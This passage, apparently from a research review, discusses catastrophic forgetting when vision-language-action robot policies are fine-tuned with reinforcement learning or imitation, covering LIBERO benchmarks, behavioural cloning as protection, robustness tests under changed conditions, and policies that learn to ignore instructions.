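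The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. Hu and colleagues' longer tasks, from LIBERO-10, caused no forgetting, but the policy started at 83% success on them and gained only 7 points. They also trained Pi0 on four quite different kitchen tasks: turning a sink spout, turning on a tap, closing a drawer and pressing a button on a coffee machine. Average forgetting was again about zero, but success rose only from 19% to 30%, so this test also involved little new learning that could cause forgetting.

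Kim and colleagues applied the same recipe to assembly tasks that require precise contact, using a newer version of GR00T. When the policy learned to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut in sequence, forgetting averaged about 4 points. But its final success rate was 59%, compared with 69% for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The recipe preserved old skills but did not improve them much, at least within the 500,000 steps allowed for each task.

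The paper's own method keeps the VLA fixed during reinforcement learning and trains a small network to adjust its movements. Without protection, forgetting in this small network was 43 points. Training the network to copy its old outputs on 100 stored attempts per task reduced forgetting to 6.5 points and raised final success to 92%. This is again behavioural cloning, and as in *Continual World*, it worked best when the critic was free to learn the current task.

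Tests that match the training conditions too closely can also overstate retention. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiments with 1,000 stored samples and again found almost no forgetting. They then tested the old tasks with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting, object layout or wording of the instruction. Compared with its performance under the same changes just after learning each task, the policy lost an average of 40 points on Spatial, 48 on Object, 42 on Goal and 16 on LIBERO-10.

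These results come from one run of one imitation-trained model. Hu and colleagues altered the cameras and lighting, but each task kept the same altered conditions in training and testing, so those experiments don't establish whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem.

### Whether instructions prevent conflict

An instruction, like any goal input, helps a policy distinguish two tasks in the same scene only if the policy uses it. During plain fine-tuning on one task, the instruction never changes, so a policy that ignores it can do just as well.

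Imitation experiments show that fine-tuning a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a new task can make it worse at what it could do before. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that training on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube made a real robot worse at following other instructions. In a related simulation, the policy reached 93% success on new tasks, while its success on earlier ones fell from 90.8% to 16.6%.

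*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that vision-language-action models often repeat the behaviour they learned for a familiar scene even when given a different instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which policies tie an instruction to one fixed action even when the scene requires another. In both cases the input contains enough information to choose correctly, but the policy has learned a shortcut.

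LIBERO-Goal is a natural test for this because its tasks share one scene but differ in what the robot must do. They include putting cream cheese in a bowl and putting the bowl on a plate, the same two tasks that interfered in Du and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues left this suite out. Their policy improved on untrained tasks, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not badly damage its use of instructions, but they didn't test it on tasks that only the instruction distinguishes.
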